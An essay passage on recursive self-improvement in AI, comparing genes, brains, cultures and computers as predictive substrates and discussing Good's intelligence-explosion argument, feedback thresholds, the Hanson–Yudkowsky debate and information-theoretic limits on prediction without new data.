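# Self-Improving Computation: Whether Machines Can Raise Their Own Power to Predict

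## Prediction, computation and the idea of a self-improving machine

Self-improving computation is computation whose results make the computer, its software or its successors better at the work that produced those results. Programmers have built modest versions since the 1950s, when they wrote the first draughts programs that adjusted their own play. The subject has become much more pressing because AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. It raises the questions of whether computation differs in this respect from older stores of knowledge, and whether the improvement can sustain itself or fades once people stop working on it.

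Genomes, brains and written cultures are older than computers, and each is a physical medium that stores regularities from the past and produces predictions from them. A plant's genome, for instance, may hold instructions to flower when the days lengthen, which work because long days have reliably come before warm weather. We can call any such medium, including a computer, a "predictive substrate". Comparing substrates requires a way to score their predictions.

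### Scoring a prediction

To a statistician, a prediction is a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. A forecast of "rain 80%, dry 20%" is easier to score than "it may well rain tomorrow". The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the true outcome a probability of 50% loses 1 bit, one who gave it 80% loses 0.32 bits, and one who gave it 1% loses 6.64 bits.

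Suppose it rains on four days out of five, and three forecasters each give the same probability of rain every day. The one who says 80% loses an average of 0.72 bits a day, and the one who says 50% loses 1 bit. The one who says 99% loses 1.34 bits, nearly all of it because of the single dry day. The third forecaster does worse than the second despite favouring the correct outcome on four of the five days. The best constant forecast for those days is 80%, the true frequency. Exaggerating beyond that loses more on the dry day than it gains on the rainy ones, which is why people who care about honest probabilities like this score.

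Predictive capacity is how much probability a system gives to the true outcomes of cases it has not seen, for a given amount of data and computation. The cases must be new because a low loss proves little if the system has already seen the answers. A notebook recording last week's weather, for example, would "predict" that week perfectly. Data and computation are held fixed because almost any system predicts better with more of both, and the interesting case is a system that improves without more of either.

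### How a language model is trained, and then run

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words and fragments of words. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. At that stage, it spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss is about 17 bits per token.

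To lower the loss, the training program feeds the model real text, computes the log loss on each token that came next, and works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that loss. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Predicting the next token of a physics textbook or a court judgment is hard without some understanding of physics or law, so a good deal of general knowledge ends up in the parameters. Later stages of training usually reward whole answers, such as those that pass a test or that people prefer.

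When someone uses the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Machine-learning engineers call this "inference", a term they took from statistics, where it means reaching a conclusion about something unobserved from evidence and a fitted model. Here the evidence is the text so far, and the unobserved part is its continuation. Large-scale inference is next-token prediction repeated a very large number of times. Each token takes a calculation over billions of parameters, a long piece of reasoning runs to many thousands of tokens, and a company may serve millions of people from copies of one model.

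Compute is the amount of calculation available. AI developers use training compute to build models, inference compute to run them, and experiment compute to test research ideas, often on smaller trial models.

People have already made this process much more efficient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a narrow measure, and they add that a fuller account would include what models can do and how the gains depend on scale. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much room there was for a machine to find such improvements itself.

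### Where a machine could improve itself

The shallowest form of self-improvement changes only a model's answers. A model can draft a reply, criticise the draft and write a better one without changing its parameters, but the gain usually disappears when the conversation ends. A deeper form changes the parameters themselves. The model can produce worked solutions or other text, and engineers or an automatic process can train it on the best of them so that the gain lasts.

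The training method and the code form a deeper layer. A model proposes changes to the algorithm that trains its successor, or to the "harness", the prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent. The next layer is the hardware, where AI can help design the chips it runs on. The last layer is the organisation that builds the system, which decides what to try, which experiments get the compute, and when a result is good enough to use.

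*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along similar lines, though without a category for hardware. It adds a separate category for ways of telling a better version from a worse one, which apply across all these layers. By its definition, a system improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator.

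Chen and colleagues use the word "verifier" only for evaluators that come with a guarantee, such as a proof checker. Here it means anything that can distinguish good outputs from bad, whether a proof checker, a test suite, a real outcome or another model, because the wider definition makes layers easier to compare. These verifiers vary widely in quality, and in the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, the demonstrated self-improvement was stronger where the checking was stronger.

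Nearly all of that research concerns what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, outside standard. The open-ended kind, in which the system also rewrites the standard or the process by which it improves, is rare in their collection. They warn that their count may miss the most advanced examples, because they can see work inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish.

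### Good's argument

The classic argument for runaway self-improvement comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an early version. Good suggested that once people had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build the equivalent of a baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it for a much larger and more economical machine. He thought an "explosive" development would follow, meaning progress far faster than any science had seen, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none.

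Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) stated the argument in the form now usually quoted. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the paper concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

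In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the reasoning as follows. A machine better than humans at design can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed this first machine, it is one of the machines that humans can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows, and the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, provided each one does what it is capable of.

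But machines can keep improving forever without an explosion. Suppose the second machine is 20% better than the first, the third 10% better than the second, and the fourth 5% better than the third, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 46% better than the first. Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on a further assumption that he did not spell out, that each better machine is also *enough* better at designing machines. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems" (quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of quotations by Cunningham, 2026).

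That is an empirical claim, and it could be false. The easy designs may be found first, so that a cleverer machine faces harder problems and makes no more progress than its predecessor did. Or the designer may improve while something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, holds up the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues take both possibilities seriously, and conclude that even a machine that fits Good's description may not lead to the explosion he predicted.

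Chalmers traces a related argument, about speed, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. In it, human-level AI designs processors, and processor speed doubles for every two years of *the designers'* working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. These intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop this well short of infinity. He also points out that the speed argument is logically independent of Good's, since the machines could get faster without getting any cleverer. But it depends on an assumption much like Good's, that each doubling takes no more thought than the last.

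### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

People now call this family of ideas recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they mean different things by it. Two of the economists' co-authors work at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and they describe three uses of the term in a METR note. Some people use it whenever a model's capabilities feed back into better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A third group uses it for a process that runs with full autonomy.

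Under the first use of the term, RSI is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. RSI in the third use has not happened. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, define RSI as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that "we are not there yet". Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' own productivity starts to compound.

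So two people can agree on every fact about an AI laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI is under way there. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development under human supervision. This counts as RSI under the first definition but not under the third. The figure is not enough to decide under the second, which requires a growth rate rather than a share of the work.

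Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. A laboratory with no humans could make slower progress every year if ideas ran short, while human researchers could speed up every year with AI help. It seems best to give each its own name.

Self-improvement is a change to a system, produced by the system's own work, that makes it perform better. It is *recursive* if it also makes the system or its successor better at producing the next improvement. A model that corrects a date in its own essay has improved only its output. If a model finds a better training method and its successor is then better at finding training methods, the improvement is recursive, even if people checked every line. Recursive improvement need not be fast or autonomous. Self-sustaining acceleration is the much stronger claim that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or physical compute.

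### Two thresholds

Talk of AI "crossing the threshold" of self-improvement conflates two events. The first is a qualitative change, in which a substrate becomes able to change how it predicts. A program that adjusts its parameters after each mistake has this ability, while a printed tide table does not. Computers passed this threshold long ago, and Good could already refer in 1962 to programs that used reinforcement. The second is a quantitative change, in which the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself. A system can improve itself daily without ever reaching that point.

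A sum makes the second threshold clear. Let feedback strength be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes through the loop. Suppose engineers supply one unit from outside, and the strength is 0.5. The better system then contributes half a unit of its own, that half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and the total creeps up to 2. In general, for a strength *f* below 1,

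1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *f*)

At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1, every round adds one unit, so the total grows without limit but at a steady rate. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

| Feedback strength | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
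| 1 | 4 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |

After three rounds, processes at 0.9 and 1.1 look similar, and with noisy measurements one could easily mistake the first for the second. By round fifty, the process at 0.9 has nearly stopped, while the one at 1.1 has passed a thousand. Early signs of rapid self-improvement are therefore weak evidence of whether a system is above or below 1.

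The series is a toy model because it holds the feedback strength constant, whereas a real loop may weaken as the easy improvements run out or strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. Its threshold is also not directly comparable to those in formal growth models, such as the models of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who ask whether the *growth rate* rises as the technology improves.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this arithmetic with the first human-made critical reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose and then settled each time, as the sum does when *k* is below 1. After one more pull, *k* was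 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The level climbed that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. With the same *k* from prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The multiplication factor determined whether the reaction would sustain itself, and the time each round took determined how fast it grew.

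Yudkowsky rightly disclaims any argument by analogy. Fermi understood atoms well enough to calculate in advance roughly where the threshold lay, and nobody can do that for minds or for AI research. Yudkowsky instead describes a range of cases. In the "fizzle", each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computation, and *k* stays below 1. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy over many decades. In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because an AI could put its gains straight into faster hardware and better algorithms for its own thinking. He argues that people never had that option, since agriculture, science and computers all brought enormous gains but no one could use them to get a larger brain or quicker neurons.

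## How genes, brains and cultures improved their own predictions

Genomes, brains and cultures have all changed how they make predictions as well as the predictions themselves, and biologists have watched one such change happen in the laboratory. Computers are therefore not the first predictive substrate able to improve itself, and Yudkowsky's narrower point about brains and neurons does not imply that they are. The substrates differ in how much of the process they could change and in how long each correction took.

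### Genes

A genome in effect predicts the conditions that offspring will meet. Genes for thick winter fur, for example, help only if the winters stay cold. When a prediction is wrong, organisms with those genes tend to die early or have fewer young than others, so those genes become rarer. This correction takes at least one generation, which is about twenty minutes for a fast-growing bacterium and more than twenty years for people. A useful mutation then needs many generations to spread.

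DNA carries the instructions for the machinery that copies and repairs it, so a mutation can change the rate of later mutations. This happened in an experiment that has kept 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, six of the 12 acquired faults in DNA repair or upkeep that raised their mutation rates about 100-fold. Most of these lineages later evolved lower rates. The usual explanation is that a high mutation rate produces improvements sooner but also damages working genes, and the damage matters more once a population has made the easy improvements.

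Sex changed the process more deeply. If two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, the two lineages compete, and one mutation may die out. Sexual reproduction can combine both mutations in one offspring.

Biologists have long argued about whether natural selection can improve "evolvability", the capacity to produce useful variation, because selection favors traits that help an organism now, not mutations that its descendants will need. An early hint that it can came from the same *E. coli* populations. Akst reported in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation. Wagner (2022) still complained that there was little experimental evidence.

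### Breeding bacteria for evolvability

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can live in an unshaken tube of broth in two ways. Cells that overproduce cellulose form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Cells that make no cellulose can colonise the mat. Each type creates conditions in which the other does well.

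The researchers started each tube from a single mat-forming type, left it for six days, spread a sample on a plate and looked for a colony of non-producers. If they found one, they used it to seed a fresh tube, which then had three days to produce a mat-former. Because each tube began with a single colony, every switch required a new mutation. The researchers discarded any lineage that failed to switch in time and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Whole lineages therefore competed over how reliably they could switch, in addition to the usual competition between cells inside each tube. The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages this way.

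One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, much as in *E. coli*, lineages with broken DNA repair took over, with mutation rates about 300 and 350 times normal across the whole genome. In the remaining group, the general mutation rate stayed the same over 80 switches, but the rate in one small part of one gene rose to more than 10,000 times the original.

The gene codes for an enzyme that keeps cellulose production switched off. The seven DNA letters GGTGCCC appear near the gene's start. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands sometimes separate and rejoin out of alignment, which adds or removes a copy of those seven letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy changes how everything after it is read. The enzyme fails, and the cell starts making cellulose. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene. Gaining two more also repairs it, because three extra copies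 add 21 letters, a multiple of three. The strands slip more often when there are more copies, so the gene then switches between working and broken more often.

Barnett and colleagues could also trace how the switch arose, because they had identified and ordered more than 500 mutations. The lineage first acquired 24 mutations in or near the gene, each of which flipped it from one state to the other. Some weakened the enzyme, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, until it did so 30 times as much as its ancestor. Heavily read DNA is more prone to this kind of slip, so the slipping rate had tripled before any extra copy appeared. One extra copy raised it another 150-fold. Each mutation immediately benefited the cell that carried it, so the lineage did not have to bear a disadvantage first for the sake of a future benefit, which largely answers the old objection.

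This change cut the share of lineages that died at each switch from 26% to 10%. In a harsher follow-up, the researchers started 32 lineages with one extra copy, cut their populations to a thirtieth and gave them only 24 hours per switch. Every lineage that made its first switch by losing the extra copy died at the next one. After ten switches, the surviving lineages averaged eight extra copies, and some had 16.

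Faster switching also helped the bacteria adapt in other ways. When mat-formers became non-producers through the repeat, 21% of the transitions came with a further mutation, compared with 6% of transitions by another route. At least some of these extra mutations seem to have been independently useful.

The switch works because the same two conditions kept alternating, so it is closer to memory than to foresight. Rainey, quoted in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), says that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was contrived and that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature. Disease-causing bacteria that face an immune system may face similar selection, and their genomes contain many mutation-prone switches of this kind.

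Genes can also become easier to improve without a change in the mutation rate. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new colour. The strongly selected proteins folded better and so tolerated more mutations, and they evolved the new colour faster.

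The vertebrate immune system contains a second evolutionary process. When a B cell, the type of white blood cell that makes antibodies, meets a microbe that its antibody fits loosely, the cell multiplies, and its antibody genes mutate about a million times faster than normal. The descendants whose antibodies bind more tightly keep dividing and most of the others die, so within a few weeks the antibodies fit much better. This is a faster form of evolution, itself produced by evolution, with generations that last hours and rapid mutation confined to the genes where it is useful. The animal's young inherit the machinery but not the improved antibody genes, so they have to repeat the search.

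### Brains

Brains have the same problem with inheritance, but they learn about far more than microbes do. A brain predicts what its senses will pick up next and what will follow from an action. It can detect an error in under a second, as when someone lifts an empty suitcase they expected to be full. It then adjusts the strength of connections between its neurons.

Brains can also learn how to learn. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of small puzzles, each with food under one of two new objects. The food stayed under the same object while the monkey worked on that pair. At first the monkeys improved slowly over many tries. After a few hundred pairs, they nearly always chose correctly from the second try onwards. They stuck with the first object they lifted if it had food under it, and switched if it didn't. Knowing the answer for one pair didn't help with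 the next, so their method of learning had improved.

All this happens within a fixed architecture. A person can learn to read, to use probabilities or to check their work, and will probably predict better as a result. But nobody can find the connections that hold a mistaken belief and correct them directly. The rules by which neurons adjust their connections come largely from the genome and are much the same as they were in the first farmers. A person's knowledge is lost at death unless they have passed it on through example or language, which is slow and loses a good deal of it.

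### Cultures

Writing made it much easier to pass knowledge on. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses for centuries, and their successors used the records to work out that eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. A single observer lives through only three or four of these cycles and misses many eclipses because of cloud or daylight, so the pattern would have been very hard to find from memory.

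Statistics let people do more with such records. Suppose half of all patients recover from some illness without treatment, and a doctor sees seven out of ten recover on a new drug. If the drug does nothing, the chance of a result at least that good is about 17%. With 70 recoveries out of 100, the chance is about 0.004%. Doctors had kept notes for thousands of years before anyone could do this calculation, and without it they had little idea how far to trust a run of good results.

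The scientific method improved how people correct their predictions. People find out sooner that they are wrong when they run controlled experiments and replicate them, and publication lets others find out too. Scientists were improving their verifiers, in the sense introduced earlier. Correcting a prediction may take minutes at a laboratory bench, or generations if it concerns soil or government. Cultures have changed their records, instruments, methods and institutions, while the brains that use them have stayed much the same.

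### More people, more ideas

If cultures improve their own means of improvement, history should show some acceleration. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a model of how this could work. Ideas are unlike food in that everyone can use the same one. If each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, a population twice as large produces twice as many, and everyone benefits from all of them. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population, *P*:

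growth rate of technology = *g* × *P*

Kremer combined this with an old assumption from Thomas Malthus, that for most of history populations grew until there was only just enough food per person. Better farming then led to more people rather than richer people. Population growth follows the growth of technology, so that

growth rate of population = *c* × *P*

The constant *c* combines *g* with a measure of how quickly extra workers run short of land. The growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas under exponential growth the rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. If it took 4,000 years to go from 5 million people to 10 million, it would take 2,000 years to reach 20 million and another 1,000 to reach 40 million. As with Solomonoff's processors, the intervals add up to a finite time, here 8,000 years, at which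 point the population would be infinite.

The model fits the long record surprisingly well. As Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500, the largest, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. But these are only four cases, and they differed in native crops and animals as well as in population.

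Population growth eventually stopped accelerating. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, mainly because people have fewer children as they become richer. People kept having new ideas, but those ideas no longer led to more people. A feedback loop can evidently speed up for thousands of years and still stop when one of its links changes.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

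In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on their shared blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Yudkowsky accepted that earlier substrates had sometimes improved their own methods, but thought they had barely changed the most important part of those methods. He distinguished the "object level", which is whatever a process improves, from the "meta level", which is the process itself. When evolution produces a better amoeba, mutation and selection work exactly as before. Rarely, a product changes the process, as sex did, and evolution speeds up. But genes otherwise do not change how natural selection works, and although brains produced writing and science, these inventions had a "comparatively shallow" effect on the brain itself.

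Evolution produced brains, but brains could not rewrite evolution or even their own basic design. Yudkowsky called a process that its products cannot rewrite a protected meta level. An AI that understood its own design and could rewrite it down to the machine code would have no such protection, and each improvement could directly improve whatever produces the next one. He concluded that we cannot simply extend the historical growth curve to such a system, because the curve comes from optimisers that stayed roughly constant while their products accumulated, and this optimiser would be growing too.

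Hanson replied that economies already improve their own means of improvement. People use tools to make better tools, then use those to improve the original ones. When such a cycle is short and strong, a set of tools can improve together very quickly, but these "storms" usually run out. He counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could provide a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a team that used its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Despite this head start, the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this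 was because good tools depend on "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AI minds, or a single one.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure mainly to weak recursion, meaning that what the team produced did not improve its own abilities enough. This explanation seems right, if incomplete, because a mouse makes a computer easier to use but does little to improve the thinking of the person designing the next one.

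Hanson then tried to test the theory against history. If changes at the meta level matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. The last three big jumps came with the first humans, farming and industry. They seem to have been similar in size, but Hanson read the theory as implying that the first should have been by far the largest. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that the decisive change was the growth of networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

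Yudkowsky objected that growth is a poor measure of how fast a process optimises. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves than before. He preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that the next change at the meta level would cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had no clear connection with such changes.

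I think Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange. If the effects of meta-level changes are too tangled to find in the historical record, the record cannot be much evidence that the next one will be explosive. He was also right that being able to change one's own workings does not mean knowing how to improve them. His own forecast is weaker. In his 2013 restatement, *Foom Debate, Again*, he treats the ability to redesign minds as one new factor among the many dozens that have come and gone over the last few million years. Growth greatly and lastingly sped up only three times in that period, so he thinks one more factor is unlikely to speed it up that much again. But he calls this a "useful if weak" starting point, and three events are little evidence when none of them involved redesigning a mind.

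### Science as a test case

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that science is already a recursively self-improving system, because scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments and computers, which they use to make more discoveries. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown roughly exponentially, yet he thought progress had been roughly linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though far more people were working on it.

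Chollet attributed this to friction that grows with knowledge. Discoveries get harder, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers must study longer before they can contribute. He expected self-improving AI to face similar problems. He also argued that most of a person's problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

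One answer to this, from Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, is that science has improved nearly everything except the scientist. An AI that does research and discovers a better way to train such AIs would be changing the researcher, which science has had to leave fixed.

One can also question whether scientific progress was linear, since the answer depends largely on how it is measured. Physicists' opinions about which discoveries mattered most may well give a flat line for the twentieth century, while the number of calculations a dollar could buy rose steeply and exponentially over the second half of it. Neither measure is obviously the correct one.

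The answer I find most persuasive is that discoveries were slow to produce more scientists. They helped pay for them only indirectly, through economic growth and government budgets, and each scientist takes more than two decades to raise and train. If a discovery halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips almost at once. The feedback could then be much stronger than it has been in science, even if each discovery is harder than the last. Chollet's frictions would still apply, and nobody can tell from the history of science alone which effect would be stronger. But that history does show that a process can be recursive for centuries without exploding.

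Yudkowsky took encouragement from a different case, the human brain. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts from the debate, points out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and that their lines split only a few million years ago, yet a series of improvements has put human brains far ahead. He guessed, while claiming no authority on the matter, that one improvement had led to another. This is some evidence that better minds need not be exponentially harder to design. But evolution made those improvements, not the brains themselves, and we could hardly be discussing them if our own line had stopped improving. *New report*, Yudkowsky's 2013 summary of his later work, calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much better a mind one gets by putting mental work into designing minds. Chollet in effect argues that these returns are low.

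### Comparing the four substrates

| | Genes | Brains | Cultures | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Nearly exact, but mostly limited to offspring | No direct copying; teaching passes on a part | Exact for texts, but each reader has to learn the contents | Exact for everything a model has learned |
| **Speed of correction** | A generation, from minutes to decades; hours in immune cells | Under a second to years | Minutes to centuries | A fraction of a second for small training steps, often months for a new large model |
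| **Access to own workings** | None | Slight: people notice habits, not connections | Good for written methods, poor for brains | Complete for code and parameters, though the parameters are hard to understand |
| **Reach of change** | DNA, mutation rates, sex, new learning systems such as brains | Connections and ways of learning, within a fixed architecture | Tools, records, methods and institutions; hardly the brain | Answers, parameters, code, training methods and, with factories, chips |

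Computers are much faster than brains, but the difference is one of degree. Processors run through billions of steps a second, while neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most. But a computer that predicts next year's harvest has to wait as long as a farmer does to find out whether it was right.

The ability to copy what they learn makes machines different in kind from genomes and brains. Genomes could make nearly exact copies of themselves, and brains could learn within a lifetime, but neither could do both. When one copy of a language model learns something through training, engineers can put the same parameters on thousands of other machines that day. A human expert has to teach each student separately, and the students have to do most of the work.

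Access to one's own workings is also a difference of kind, but so far it has been less useful than it sounds. A program can read any parameter of a language model and change it, which no one can do with the connections in a living person's brain. But it is hard to know what value to choose, because a trained model's knowledge is usually spread over a great many parameters, each of which plays a part in many different answers. An engineer who finds a mistake can seldom identify the parameter that caused it, and an edit that corrects one fact may disturb others. A model with access to its own parameters would face the same difficulty. In practice, developers mostly leave the adjustments to a training program, which lowers the loss without anyone knowing what most of the parameters do, much as brains learn without anyone knowing what most of their connections do.

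Code is much easier to work with because people write it for other people to read. An AI that can program can propose a specific change to a training method, and its developers can run the new version and measure the result. So for now, the few thousand lines of code that control training may be a better target for self-improvement than the billions of numbers that training produces.

In principle, machines also differ in kind from genes and brains in how much of themselves they can change. A bacterium can alter its mutation rate but cannot replace natural selection, whereas a program can rewrite the program that trains its successor. In practice, people still set the goals, supply the chips and decide which changes to keep. Today's AI systems can change more of their own workings than genes or brains ever could, but they cannot yet change themselves as freely as Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

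## Whether computation can improve predictions without new data

A machine that can rewrite its own code still has only the data it started with, unless it collects more. This leads to the strongest objection in principle to self-improving prediction. If everything a system knows about the world came from its data, it seems unable to learn more about the world by changing its own code.

### The data processing inequality

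Information theory has an exact version of this objection. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the data that someone has collected about it, and *Y* anything that a computer works out from *X*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable lowers the expected log loss of the best possible prediction of the other. This is the data processing inequality. It holds for any calculation, as long as the computer adds no other information about *W*.

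Suppose a camera takes a blurred picture of a number plate. If a 3 and an 8 would have left exactly the same pixels, no software can work out from those pixels which digit was on the plate. But if the pixels would differ slightly, sharpening the picture may let a person read a digit that they couldn't read before. The sharpened picture contains no more information about the plate than the blurred one did, but the information is now in a form the person can use.

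The inequality therefore limits what the data can support, and a predictor may be a long way from that limit. We can measure how far by splitting the expected log loss in two:

expected log loss = *H*(outcome | data) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

*H*(outcome | data) is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the data. The other term is the excess loss. It compares *p*, the best probabilities that the data support, with *q*, the probabilities that the model gives. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*/*q*) over the outcomes, weighted by *p*. It is zero when *p* and *q* agree and positive otherwise.

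In the earlier example of rain on four days out of five, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits a day if nothing else about the weather is known. The forecaster who always said 80% had no excess loss, the one who said 50% had an excess of 0.28 bits a day, and the one who said 99% had an excess of 0.62. Computation can remove the excess, but only new data, such as a barometer reading, can bring the loss below 0.72 bits.

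### A hidden rule and a fair coin

Sometimes all of a forecaster's loss is excess. Suppose a sequence starts with 31 random bits, and each later bit is 1 if the bits 3 and 31 places before it differ, and 0 if they match. The sequence takes more than two billion bits to repeat, and about half of them are ones. A forecaster who only counts ones and zeros will predict 50% every time and lose 1 bit per symbol.

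A computer with 1,000 recorded bits can test all 1,225 pairs of positions up to 50 places back. It finds the rule almost at once, because the correct pair predicts the next bit every time, while a wrong pair does so only about half the time. Its loss then drops from 1 bit per symbol to 0 and stays there, without any new data.

A fair coin is the opposite case. The best forecast is a 50% chance of heads, which loses 1 bit per toss, and all of that loss is remaining uncertainty. A program that analyzes a thousand past tosses and predicts a 60% chance of heads on the next will lose 1.03 bits on average. More computation can't improve on the 50% forecast, and it can make predictions worse by finding false patterns in past tosses.

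Cryptographers build sequences that fall between these cases. Their generators use a fixed rule to stretch a short random seed into a long string, and the rule is designed so that nobody can work backwards to the seed in a reasonable time. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values to try. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that on *n* bits from a strong generator, any predictor that runs in polynomial time must lose almost *n* bits, about as many as it would lose predicting coin flips. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. With unlimited time, a predictor could keep its total loss to about 256 bits, however long the string. The proof assumes that strong generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

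The split between remaining uncertainty and excess loss is exact, but part of the excess may be impossible to remove with any computer that could be built.

### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that would find any rule a computer could follow. It considers every program that prints a sequence of bits and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program's length, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. It then discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far. The probability it assigns to a 1 coming next is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

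If a 500-bit program generates the data, Solomonoff's predictor gives that program a starting weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. It therefore gives the true sequence at least that much probability, so its total log loss is at most 500 bits however long the sequence is. It incurs little loss after learning the rule. If the world also involves chance, a similar bound applies to the excess loss.

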